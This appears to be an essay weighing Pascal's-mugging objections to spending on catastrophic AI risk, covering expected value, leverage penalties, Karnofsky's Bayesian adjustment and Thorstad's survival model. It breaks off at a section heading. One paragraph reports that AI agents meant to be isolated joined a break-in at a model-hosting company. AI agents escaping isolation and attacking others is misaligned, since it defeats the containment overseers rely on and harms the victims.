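# Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Stakes in Spending on Catastrophic AI Risk

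## Pascal's mugging and the chance of making a difference

Some researchers, funders and officials think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A single grant or career is unlikely to determine whether that happens. Supporters of funding prevention often argue that so many lives are at stake that even a tiny chance of averting the catastrophe has a higher expected value than anything else the money could buy. Critics call arguments of this kind "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money.

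### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 people or a vaccine project that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives. The vaccine project's is (0.01 × 2,000) + (0.99 × 0), or 20 lives. A funder who maximises expected value picks the vaccine project, even though it has a 99 in 100 chance of saving nobody.

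Many people accept that, but the expected-value rule works the same way however extreme the numbers get. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain, and that treating the two as equivalent when making a decision is counter-intuitive. Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades without limit "fanaticism". Pascal's mugging illustrates the problem with a story about a robbery.

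### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the first version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and it has more digits than the known universe has atoms.

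Yudkowsky grants that the stranger is almost certainly lying but argues that this doesn't solve the problem. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities before any evidence comes in, under which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A world with simulators and meddling wizards needs a long program, so it starts out extremely improbable. The number 3↑↑↑↑3, however, needs only a short one. If the mugger adds another arrow, his story becomes slightly more complicated and therefore slightly less probable, but the stake grows by far more than the probability falls. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3.

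Yudkowsky worried less about people, who would laugh and walk away, than about machines. If a program mechanically calculated expected values, its choices would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities, and nothing on the actual Earth would affect them. He considered penalising hypotheses that require enormous amounts of computation, but noticed that the same penalty would favour the theory that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He ended the post without a solution.

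Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the problem as a short dialogue with sums that a reader can check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He also refuses ten times the contents, but admits that he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal reasonably replies that his probability falls as the promise grows. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is far less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts the man has that much money.

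So the mugger stops offering money. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite quantity of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes that night at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is then 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the day Pascal gives up. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

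By then Pascal has conceded that he values happy days without upper limit, each as much as the last, and that he has no aversion to risk. He has also assigned a single probability to every promise the mugger might make, before hearing the promise. When the mugger offered livres, Pascal lowered the probability as the offer rose, but he stopped doing so when the mugger offered magic. Had he continued, the result would have depended on whether the probability fell as fast as the promise grew. Yudkowsky denies that it would in his argument about short programs.

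Both versions take their name from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. Critics can easily answer the wager because the reward is infinite. For every god who rewards believers, they can imagine another who rewards only atheists, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the rival wagers have equal expected value. Finite stakes don't cancel this way. People carry out their threats at least slightly more often than they do the reverse, so the mugger is at least slightly more likely to kill his simulated people if he isn't paid than if he is, and a slight difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous. When Bostrom's Pascal tries to escape by admitting doubts about infinite values, the mugger replies that "my powers are strictly finite".

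A more practical objection is that paying is a ruinous policy. Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, observes that a world that gave in to such claims would end up giving all its resources to con artists who say they are aliens. His suggested reply to the mugger is that he would gladly help a real stranded alien, so he can't waste the money on someone who looks human and offers no evidence. Cohen then turns to a prominent argument for AI doom. The comparison is harder to dismiss in Balfour's version (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, which involves no magic. A stranger in a pub wants a pint, and he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal but real chance that an everyday action affects it. He doesn't claim to be an alien, so asking him to prove that he is one doesn't answer his argument.

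### Two different probabilities

People who work on AI risk usually answer that their probabilities are far higher than the mugger's. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives the standard version of this reply, which is that the chance of reducing the risk is more like 1 percent than 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and ordinary expected-value reasoning works well at 1 percent. In conversation, people often make a cruder argument, that working on AI risk can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is high.

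The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the cruder reply is a mistake. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) asks the reader to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the outcome he is promising to avert has a 50 percent chance of happening.

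Nobody would hand over a wallet because of that reply. The 50 percent is the *baseline risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens if you do nothing. The probability that matters to your decision is the *difference-making probability*, the probability that your act averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

A high baseline risk can do little to raise the chance that paying the stranger makes a difference. Thornley leaves the size of a bajillion open, so this example uses a quadrillion. Your payment makes a difference only if the coin was going to land tails and the stranger can really turn it, which has a probability of one half times one quadrillionth. With 10 quadrillion people at stake, paying him saves 5 people in expectation. If hell were certain, it would save 10, and if the chance of hell were only 1 percent, it would save a tenth of a person. Baseline risk limits the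 difference anyone can make and scales the answer up or down. But nearly all the improbability in the story comes from whether the stranger is honest, which baseline risk doesn't affect.

Thornley concludes that anyone who wants to rebut the charge of Pascal's mugging has to argue that *their own* chance of averting catastrophe is high enough, and that a high p(doom) doesn't establish this. But he also thinks the charge is false. He argues that what happens with AI is still unsettled, and estimates that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Each reader can therefore influence someone who influences someone who makes the decisions, so he thinks their chances of making a difference are far higher than the minuscule ones in Pascal's mugging.

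That second claim has much less support than the first. Being four introductions away from a president tells you little about how often a message passed along such a chain changes a decision, and a bajillion to one is an easy standard to beat. An older forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, attempts to quantify the effect of one extra career in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One model assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, so each added person averts about 10 microdooms. Another assumes diminishing returns and a 20-point cut at an ideal size of 100,000 people, and gives 49 microdooms for one extra person. A third divides a 10-point cut among the 350 people already in the field and assumes that a tenth of them produce nine tenths of the effect, so the median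 worker averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286.

The post describes its own models as extremely naive. A more serious problem is that each model assumes a total reduction in risk (10 or 20 percentage points) and divides it among people. If the 10-point cut in the straight-line model were a hundredth of a point, the answer would fall from 10 in a million to 1 in 100 million, and the model gives no reason to prefer either cut. The count of 350 people is also out of date, and under the kind of diminishing returns the post assumes, a newcomer to a field ten times as large would have roughly a tenth of the effect. The models are therefore useful for seeing which assumptions a given probability of making a difference requires, but they are weak evidence that the probability is actually 10 or 49 in a million.

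None of these models includes the chance of doing harm, either. Work meant to make AI safer can make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by speeding up the technology, and people in the field disagree about which respected projects have done so. A funder needs to know the chance that a grant averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. When both are small and poorly known, it may be unclear whether the result is even positive. This problem doesn't arise in Thornley's version of the mugging, where the mugger either fixes the coin or does nothing.

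### Whose chance, and whose money?

One reply to Thornley is that he has picked the wrong target. People who insist that p(doom) is high are often answering someone who thinks that *society* is getting mugged, and they are debating whether, say, the United States should regulate AI or pay for research. An argument from high risk to worthwhile action always needs the further premise that if the risk is high, the actor has a decent chance of reducing it. Most people would readily grant that premise for a large government, or for all governments together, but for an individual it is doubtful enough that it needs to be stated and defended.

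I think this reply succeeds within its scope, though its premise may not hold even for governments. A risk can be high precisely because nobody knows how to lower it. An argument that justifies a national programme also doesn't necessarily justify each grant within it, so a funder considering a single application still faces Thornley's question.

A second reply is meant to connect the two levels. In this version of the alley story, a bajillion people can each hand over a wallet, and each wallet moves the coin a bajillionth of the way towards a guaranteed heads. Each contribution looks as hopeless as the original one. But if everyone refuses for that reason, they all face a coin flip for hell, when handing over their wallets would have guaranteed heads. Something is clearly wrong with a rule that tells all of them to refuse.

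This carries over to AI only if the contributions add up. The modified story assumes they do, but in the original, if the stranger is lying, a million people paying him achieve no more than one, because every payment depends on the same doubtful claim. AI safety work probably includes both kinds of case. Ten thousand people might each work on part of a large problem that they can solve together, so that each has a small share in a likely success. Or they might all be pursuing a method that has almost no chance of working on the systems that matter, in which case adding people barely helps. A funder who is told that every small contribution counts should ask which case applies to the work being proposed.

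### One-in-a-million risks

Lewis argues that a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference is not small enough to warrant suspicion. He had heard people say that because they put some risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replies that a lower probability makes a project proportionately less promising but does not make it a trick, and that people routinely spend effort on risks between one in a thousand and one in a million and consider this prudent.

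Lewis's main example is aviation. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, which he converts to a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 on a typical flight. He puts the risk that an engine failure leads to a fatal crash at below one in a million flights. Airlines nonetheless fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, train pilots in simulators for failures that most will never experience, and have them plan before each departure for an engine failing on take-off. Skipping one of these briefings would almost certainly cause no harm. Similarly, buildings collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structure-years or less, and any single inspection makes very little difference to that rate, yet people admire a thorough inspector. Lewis also cites asteroid defence, and puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per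 century.

Thornley's distinction makes voting a stronger example than asteroid monitoring. The asteroid figure is a baseline risk, and any one telescope makes an even smaller difference, whereas the voting figure is itself the probability of making a difference. Some early estimates that Lewis cites put the chance of casting the decisive vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, so it is below one in a million in an electorate well above 10 million. Many people still think it sensible to vote for the party they believe will govern better, because if their vote decides the election, the whole population benefits.

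There are decent objections to reading much into this. People vote for many reasons: out of habit or duty, to help sustain democracy, or to add to a margin that politicians will notice. Few of them consider the odds. Voting also takes an hour, whereas a career takes decades, and some people who accept an estimate of 50 in a million for an AI safety career find it too Pascalian to stake a career on. Airlines face their one-in-a-million risk millions of times a year, so across the industry the expected value of a safety rule becomes a fairly reliable number of lives saved, which investigators can check against the record. An attempt to prevent human extinction can't be averaged over many cases or checked in this way.

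Still, I think Lewis's modest claim survives. He needs only to show that a one-in-a-million probability is not by itself a reason to stop calculating. Perhaps people over-insure, and perhaps airlines could save money by accepting an extra disaster or two a year. In that case, he says, the spending is wrong because its expected benefit is less than its cost, which we learn by multiplying the probability by the stakes.

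Lewis says explicitly that the argument does not extend to much smaller probabilities. He defends ordinary reasoning at or above 10⁻⁶, but allows that 10⁻⁶⁰ may call for something different, and he considers even 10⁻¹⁰ reasonably Pascalian. So someone who can make a case for a chance of 10 in a million is in the same position as the airline, but the examples of pilots and voters don't support someone who says only that the chance "can't be zero."

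The one-in-a-million threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the probability depends on how the activity is divided. Lewis estimates very roughly that failing to look both ways on one road crossing carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. At one crossing a day for eighty years, that comes to around a 1 in 5 chance over a lifetime. He ends up restating his threshold as a probability of at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the activity, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts as reasonable.

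### What a claimant can inflate

Anyone who asks for money on these grounds supplies estimates of both the stakes and the chance of making a difference, and can overstate either, deliberately or not.

The stake is easier to inflate than the probability. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* values one microdoom at about 8,000 lives, a millionth of the 8 billion people now alive. A reader who replied to the post took 10³⁶ as the number of people who could eventually inhabit the Milky Way, which makes a microdoom worth 10³⁰ lives. That raises the estimated benefit of the same grant by a factor of more than 10²⁶, with no new evidence. The probability has less room to grow because it can't exceed the baseline risk. But raising it from one in a billion to one in a thousand still multiplies the expected value by a million, and often no experiment or track record exists that could show whether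 the increase was a mistake.

A funder or a government has several ways to stop an enormous claimed stake from outweighing a tiny probability. It can give a claim less credence the larger the claimed stake. It can value the lives of people now living at a fixed sum, as regulators do in cost-benefit analysis, and check whether the benefits to them cover the cost. It can leave the stake out of the calculation and set a maximum it will pay per unit of risk removed. It can treat any probability below some cut-off as zero, or it can cap how much an outcome counts, however many lives the claimant says are at stake.

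## How far a claimed stake should be believed

A funder can maximise expected value and still refuse the mugger if their belief in an offer shrinks fast enough as the offer grows. In Bostrom's story, Pascal discounts the mugger's offers this way when they are for money, but stops when the mugger offers magic. The same discount is harder to apply to AI risk, because the people who cite enormous stakes there derive them from astronomy and demography, not from a stranger's word.

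### Where the large numbers come from

The best-known estimates are in Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, 10¹⁶ more people could live lives of normal length. Bostrom treats this as the cautious figure because it leaves out space travel. Humans who settled the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, and if most future minds ran on computers, the total would be at least 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. Even on the cautious figure, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

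The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use smaller numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, and they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for more sceptical readers. The lowest figure corresponds to 10 billion people living in each century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. They then suppose that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 percent of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would therefore lower it by one in a trillion, whichever estimate of future lives is used. In expectation, that would save a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the second and 100 on the lowest.

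### A long future requires low risk

Room for 10¹⁶ lives matters only if humanity lasts long enough to fill it. *High Risk, Low Reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), uses a simple model to show how much the value of the future depends on survival. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of ending everything. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for this one, (1 − r)v in expectation for the next, (1 − r)²v for the one after, and so on. These terms add up to v/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected value of the whole future is therefore 5v, the value of surviving five centuries.

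Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, which is the difference-making probability. Survival is worth v/r, so the act is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating it is worth one century. If a century holds 10 billion lives, no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than 10 billion lives, a millionth of Bostrom's cautious figure. A higher r doesn't strengthen the case for spending, because it shortens the expected future in the same proportion as it increases the danger. Thorstad also considers futures that improve. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the act is worth fv/r, which is still only five times as much when r is 20 percent.

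Supporters of spending usually reply that the risk won't stay the same. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period in which it has dangerous technology and little ability to control it, and that the risk will then fall to almost nothing. If the risk is r this century and q in every later one, surviving this century is worth v/q, and the act is worth fv × r/q. With r at 20 percent and q at 1 in 10,000, that is 2,000 times Thorstad's answer. The multiple is this large only if the period is short. If ten more centuries at 20 percent come first, humanity has only an 11 percent chance of getting through them, and the multiple drops to a little over 200.

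There is very little evidence about whether risk will fall that far in the distant future. People who expect it to fall point to settlements on other planets, which a single disaster might not reach, or to advanced AI that would help prevent later disasters. Thorstad doubts that such reasons justify expecting so large a drop. Other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile AI could follow people there. I find these doubts reasonable, but they don't bring the stake down to one century, because someone who gives the 2,000-fold version a 1 in 100 chance still gets an expected stake 20 times Thorstad's answer from that version alone.

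The AI incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise the baseline risk r, but they are not evidence about how low q will be or how large a fraction f of the risk a given grant would remove. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

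### How fast belief has to fall

A claimant who wants a larger stake can therefore assume a lower q. Halving q doubles the value of the future, and nobody can check the assumption. The defence works only if the funder's belief falls by at least half each time the stake doubles. If the probability that a stake of size V is real, and that paying would secure it, falls at least as fast as 1/V, then the product of that probability and V never exceeds some fixed amount, and the claimant gains nothing by claiming a larger stake.

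In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal breaks even when the mugger offers 10¹⁶ happy days at a probability of 1 in 10¹⁶, an expected gain of one day. The table shows how his expected gain, in days, changes as the mugger raises the offer, under four ways Pascal's belief might respond.

| Pascal's belief as the offer V grows | 10¹⁶ days | 10¹⁸ days | 10²⁰ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
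| Falls as 1/√V | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Falls as 1/V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls as 1/V² | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Probability theory doesn't guarantee that the probability falls fast enough as the claimed stake grows. The probabilities of all the different possible stakes can't add up to more than 1, so almost every very large stake must have a very small probability. But there can be exceptions, and the mugger, who chooses the number, could name one of them.

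Under the simplicity prior in Yudkowsky's original post, the exceptions are numbers that are huge but easy to describe. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that a story that takes more than 332 bits to describe is improbable enough to cancel an offer of a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰). To cancel an offer of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the description would have to be around a googol bits long, which is far longer than any plausible version of the mugger's story.

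The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this problem is general in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He imagines an agent facing an unknown environment, represented as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. A computer program can calculate a lower bound for each of those probabilities. Priors that penalise long programs meet these conditions. There is also no upper limit on how much the agent can value an output. De Blanc shows that the expected value of any input the agent hasn't tried is then undefined.

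The proof compares how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Suppose all programs are numbered, and B(n) is the largest output that any of the first n produces on the untried input. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n. De Blanc uses B to build a sequence of hypotheses, each consistent with what the agent has seen, whose payoffs grow as fast as B. Their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. So for infinitely many of these hypotheses, the probability times the payoff is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

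De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends this to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. He lists some ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and suggests that the simplest may be to limit how much any outcome can count, which is a rule about value rather than belief.

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone designing a machine that reasons over every computable world, but it has little to do with choosing between grants. Yudkowsky complains that Bostrom's quintillion happy days are far too few to cause the trouble he had in mind, since he would readily put the chance that a stranger has magic powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. In his view, stakes that fit inside the visible universe, with its 10⁸⁰ atoms, pose no special problem for expected value. Canceling Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would take a penalty of about 173 bits, and a simplicity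 prior would not impose one, because a future in which people settle other galaxies follows from ordinary physics and needs no long extra description.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different discount in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. He reasoned that even if a world contains a vast number of people, any particular person is unlikely to be able to decide what happens to them. If the fate of V people depends on one person, someone picked at random has only about a 1 in V chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this discount a leverage penalty. It satisfies the 1/V condition directly and, unlike a flat refusal to believe in large numbers, gives a reason for doubting the claim.

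Yudkowsky worries that someone who applied the penalty strictly could never learn that they were wrong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and when his target cites the penalty, he tears a burning hole in the sky in front of a street full of witnesses. The target still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take around a googol bits of evidence, more than any human can take in. A colleague later shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give everyone now on Earth enormous leverage.

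The second half of the story seems to me more damaging because it has nothing to do with muggers, and a rule for resisting con artists shouldn't be used to settle questions in physics.

Applying the penalty more carefully removes some of the absurdity. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest than if he isn't. Seeing it raises the target's probability that the mugger is honest from 1/V to a billion/V. Multiplying by V gives an expected gain of a billion lives, so the target pays. Because V cancels out, the size of the claim doesn't affect his decision, which depends on how strong the evidence is.

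Yudkowsky still finds it odd to hand over the money while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He says that if he really saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake and start listening. But the mugger would have to produce that evidence, not just ask someone to imagine it.

A penalty of exactly 1/V also leaves two problems. First, if the target gives the mugger a probability of 1/V of saving V lives, then paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Offering a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people is an even better one, because the smaller claim is 500 times more probable and the penny also saves one life on average. Second, every possible V contributes one expected life, so the total across all of them is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity penalty, which should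 make the sum finite. He offered this as his best current idea and described the problem as "semi-open", which he later changed to "wide-open".

Philosophers call the mugger's victim "dogmatic" if he is extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this response as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. But it acknowledges that some long shots can still be worth taking under a prior that penalises large payoffs, and that strong evidence can overcome the penalty.

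That concession matters for AI, because at the scale of the real universe the evidence is easy to get. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 100 billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence would overcome. Looking around a room supplies far more than that, provided that few other beings in the history of the universe have experiences like ours. (If future civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, the evidence is weaker.)

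But everyone on Earth has this evidence, including every grant applicant, and it shows at most that people alive now could affect a very large future. Yudkowsky adds that being one of perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving that future is a small further improbability compared with being human at all. It is small next to 10⁻⁶⁸, but 10,000 out of 100 billion is still 1 in 10 million, and a funder needs a reason to think that this applicant is one of the 10,000.

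### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, accepts expected value as a goal. But he objects when people multiply several rough guesses together and treat the answer as the expected value without comparing it with everything else they know about what such actions usually achieve.

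He introduces the idea with BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers from users' reviews. The site treated every beer as though it started with 10 reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that formula, three five-star reviews raise a beer's score only to 3.97, while a hundred raise it to 4.88. The 10 imaginary reviews are a prior, and it takes a lot of real reviews to outweigh them.

For charities, Karnofsky replaces the imaginary reviews with a bell curve. Let 0 be the value of an average action and let the prior have a spread (a standard deviation) of 1, so that an action worth 1 is better than about 84 percent of the alternatives. Someone now estimates that an action is worth x. The estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2x, so its error also has a standard deviation of x. If both curves are normal, the best combined estimate is an average of the two means, each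 weighted by 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a mean of 0 and a weight of 1, and the estimate has a mean of x and a weight of 1/x². The result is

(1 × 0 + (1/x²) × x) / (1 + 1/x²) = x/(x² + 1).

Under Karnofsky's formula, a claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Above 1, larger claims are worth less. He contrasts this with the usual cautious approach, which is to assume a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless and multiply the claim by the remaining 0.01 percent. With that discount, larger claims are still worth more, and a claim of a million is worth 100, compared with about a millionth under his formula.

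GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, considers the case where the evidence is better because there are several equally rough estimates that agree and have independent errors. With k such estimates, the adjusted value rises to kx/(x² + k), which gives the following figures.

| Claimed value | 1 estimate | 4 independent estimates | 100 independent estimates |
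|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

A hundred independent estimates raise a claim of 10 from nearly worthless to better than almost any alternative, but they barely raise a claim of 1,000. Karnofsky notes that such estimates are rare in practice because analysts tend to share data and assumptions. He prefers to test a charity's story from several angles.

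The finding that larger claims end up worth less depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned this and suggested that the error might grow more slowly, for instance as the square root of x. The adjusted value would then be x/(x + 1), which keeps rising towards 1 as x grows. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. That seems right for a made-up number, but less convincing for a stake calculated from the lifetime of the Sun, where the doubt is usually about whether the grant does anything.

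### What a fat tail does

The choice of a bell curve matters even more, because under a normal prior the probability of extreme values falls far faster than 1/V. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, shows that a value of 10 is less likely than a value of 0 by a factor of about 10²². The prior largely determines the result, because the estimate carries very little information. Its error is as large as the claim, so the estimate is only about 1.65 times as likely to appear if the claim is exactly right as it is if the true value is zero, whether the claim is 10 or a billion.

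Unlike a bell curve, a prior with a fat tail makes extreme values rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose, for simplicity, that a claim is either exactly right or worth nothing. Before seeing any estimate, you think that 1 in 100 such actions is worth 100, and that actions worth ten times as much are only five times rarer, so 1 in 500 is worth 1,000 and 1 in 2,500 is worth 10,000. Seeing the estimate multiplies these odds by 1.65. The expected value is then about 1.6 for a claim of 100, 3.3 for a claim of 1,000 and 6.6 for a claim of 10,000, so the claimant is once again better off naming a larger number. If actions worth ten times as much were ten times rarer, the three claims would have the same expected value, which is the 1/V condition again.

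There are good reasons to think the true distribution has a fatter tail than a bell curve. In the comments on Karnofsky's follow-up, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a normal prior gives odds of hundreds of billions to one against a charity seven standard deviations above the mean. Someone with that prior could never accept, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution did vastly more good than ordinary charity. Shulman also derived a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the prior. If humanity had a long and populous future ahead of it, some efforts to protect that future, such as tracking asteroids, would be immensely cost-effective. A normal prior rules out immensely cost-effective charities, so it implies that humanity is doomed. This repeats the physicist's mistake in *Pascal's Muggle*, because it uses a view about charity to settle what the universe can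 contain.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should use a normal prior for lives saved. He proposed a log-normal one, under which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and maintained that the broad conclusion holds for many other shapes. A log-normal prior does eventually fall faster than 1/V, but if it is wide, this may happen only at stakes larger than any a claimant is likely to mention. Applying his formula to the logarithms and converting back also makes the discount too large, because high values pull the average of a log-normal distribution above its median. Ord thought that even the log-normal tail was too thin to fit smallpox and the Green Revolution.

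Those examples show that some actions do hundreds or thousands of times more good than others. No charity has a record beyond that range, so the examples can't show how quickly the probability falls as the claimed multiple rises from a thousand to 10²⁰. Two funders can therefore agree on every known case and still disagree completely about how far to believe a claim of 10²⁰.

### What a good case needs

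The same reply to Karnofsky argues that a competent attempt to reduce existential risk can survive his adjustment, partly because the estimate may already include the discount. If an analyst lowered her figure because it looked too good to be true, a funder who lowers it again for the same reason counts the prior twice.

In its main argument, the essay assumes that such projects either achieve the estimated reduction in risk or fail completely, and calculates how likely success must be for them to match international aid. It uses an early estimate by Anna Salamon that research on AI risk saved eight existing lives per dollar, and assumes that aid saves a life for $1,000. If Salamon's estimate is right, the research is 8,000 times as effective as aid, so it matches aid if the estimate has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Karnofsky's objection to ad hoc discounts applies here. Whether the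 estimate easily meets that threshold depends on how often claims to be 8,000 times better than a good charity turn out to be true, and most people have never seen one confirmed.

The essay's asteroid example is better supported. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the risk per century is one in a million. Astronomers spent about $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of that size. If this counts as removing a century's risk, and there are 10 billion people, every $10,000 saved one existing life plus a 10-billionth of humanity's future. The same $10,000 would save 10 lives through aid, so the survey roughly matches aid if the whole future is worth about 10 times as much as everyone now alive. That stake is far smaller than 10⁵², but on Thorstad's model, with a constant 20 percent risk per century, the future is worth only five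 centuries, which is too little for the survey to match aid. The calculation also overstates the survey's benefit, because a survey that finds nothing saves nobody, and one that found an asteroid would help only if someone could then deflect it or protect people from it.

Karnofsky replied that he had never thought his adjustment ruled out existential risk charities. He thinks that a huge potential benefit neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one, and that a funder should support it only if there is a strong overall case that it will have an effect, not just because even a tiny chance would be worth a lot. The working rules in his GiveWell post for judging such a case include asking for more evidence the more a claimant wants from him and giving most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

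The reply qualifies that last rule: evidence about one step of an argument can't make up for uncertainty about the others. Ten independent reasons to think advanced AI is dangerous would all support the same step, the baseline risk, and would leave the other steps as uncertain as before.

Yudkowsky demands better odds than many of his critics assume. He thinks people who work on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities at all, because the money is better spent on projects with at least a moderate chance of success, and such projects exist. He has written that he would not take on a long-term project for a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. However, he applies that standard to the whole effort, and accepts that each extra dollar in a large programme raises the probability of success only very slightly. A funder who follows him would need evidence that the programme has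 a real chance of working and that it would achieve less without the grant.

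## Cost-benefit tests that put a price on lives

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths by counting the people alive now, putting a fixed price on each life, and comparing the total with the cost. This method doesn't require an estimate of how many people might live in the far future. It can justify very large budgets for reducing AI risk, but the answer depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

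### The value of a statistical life

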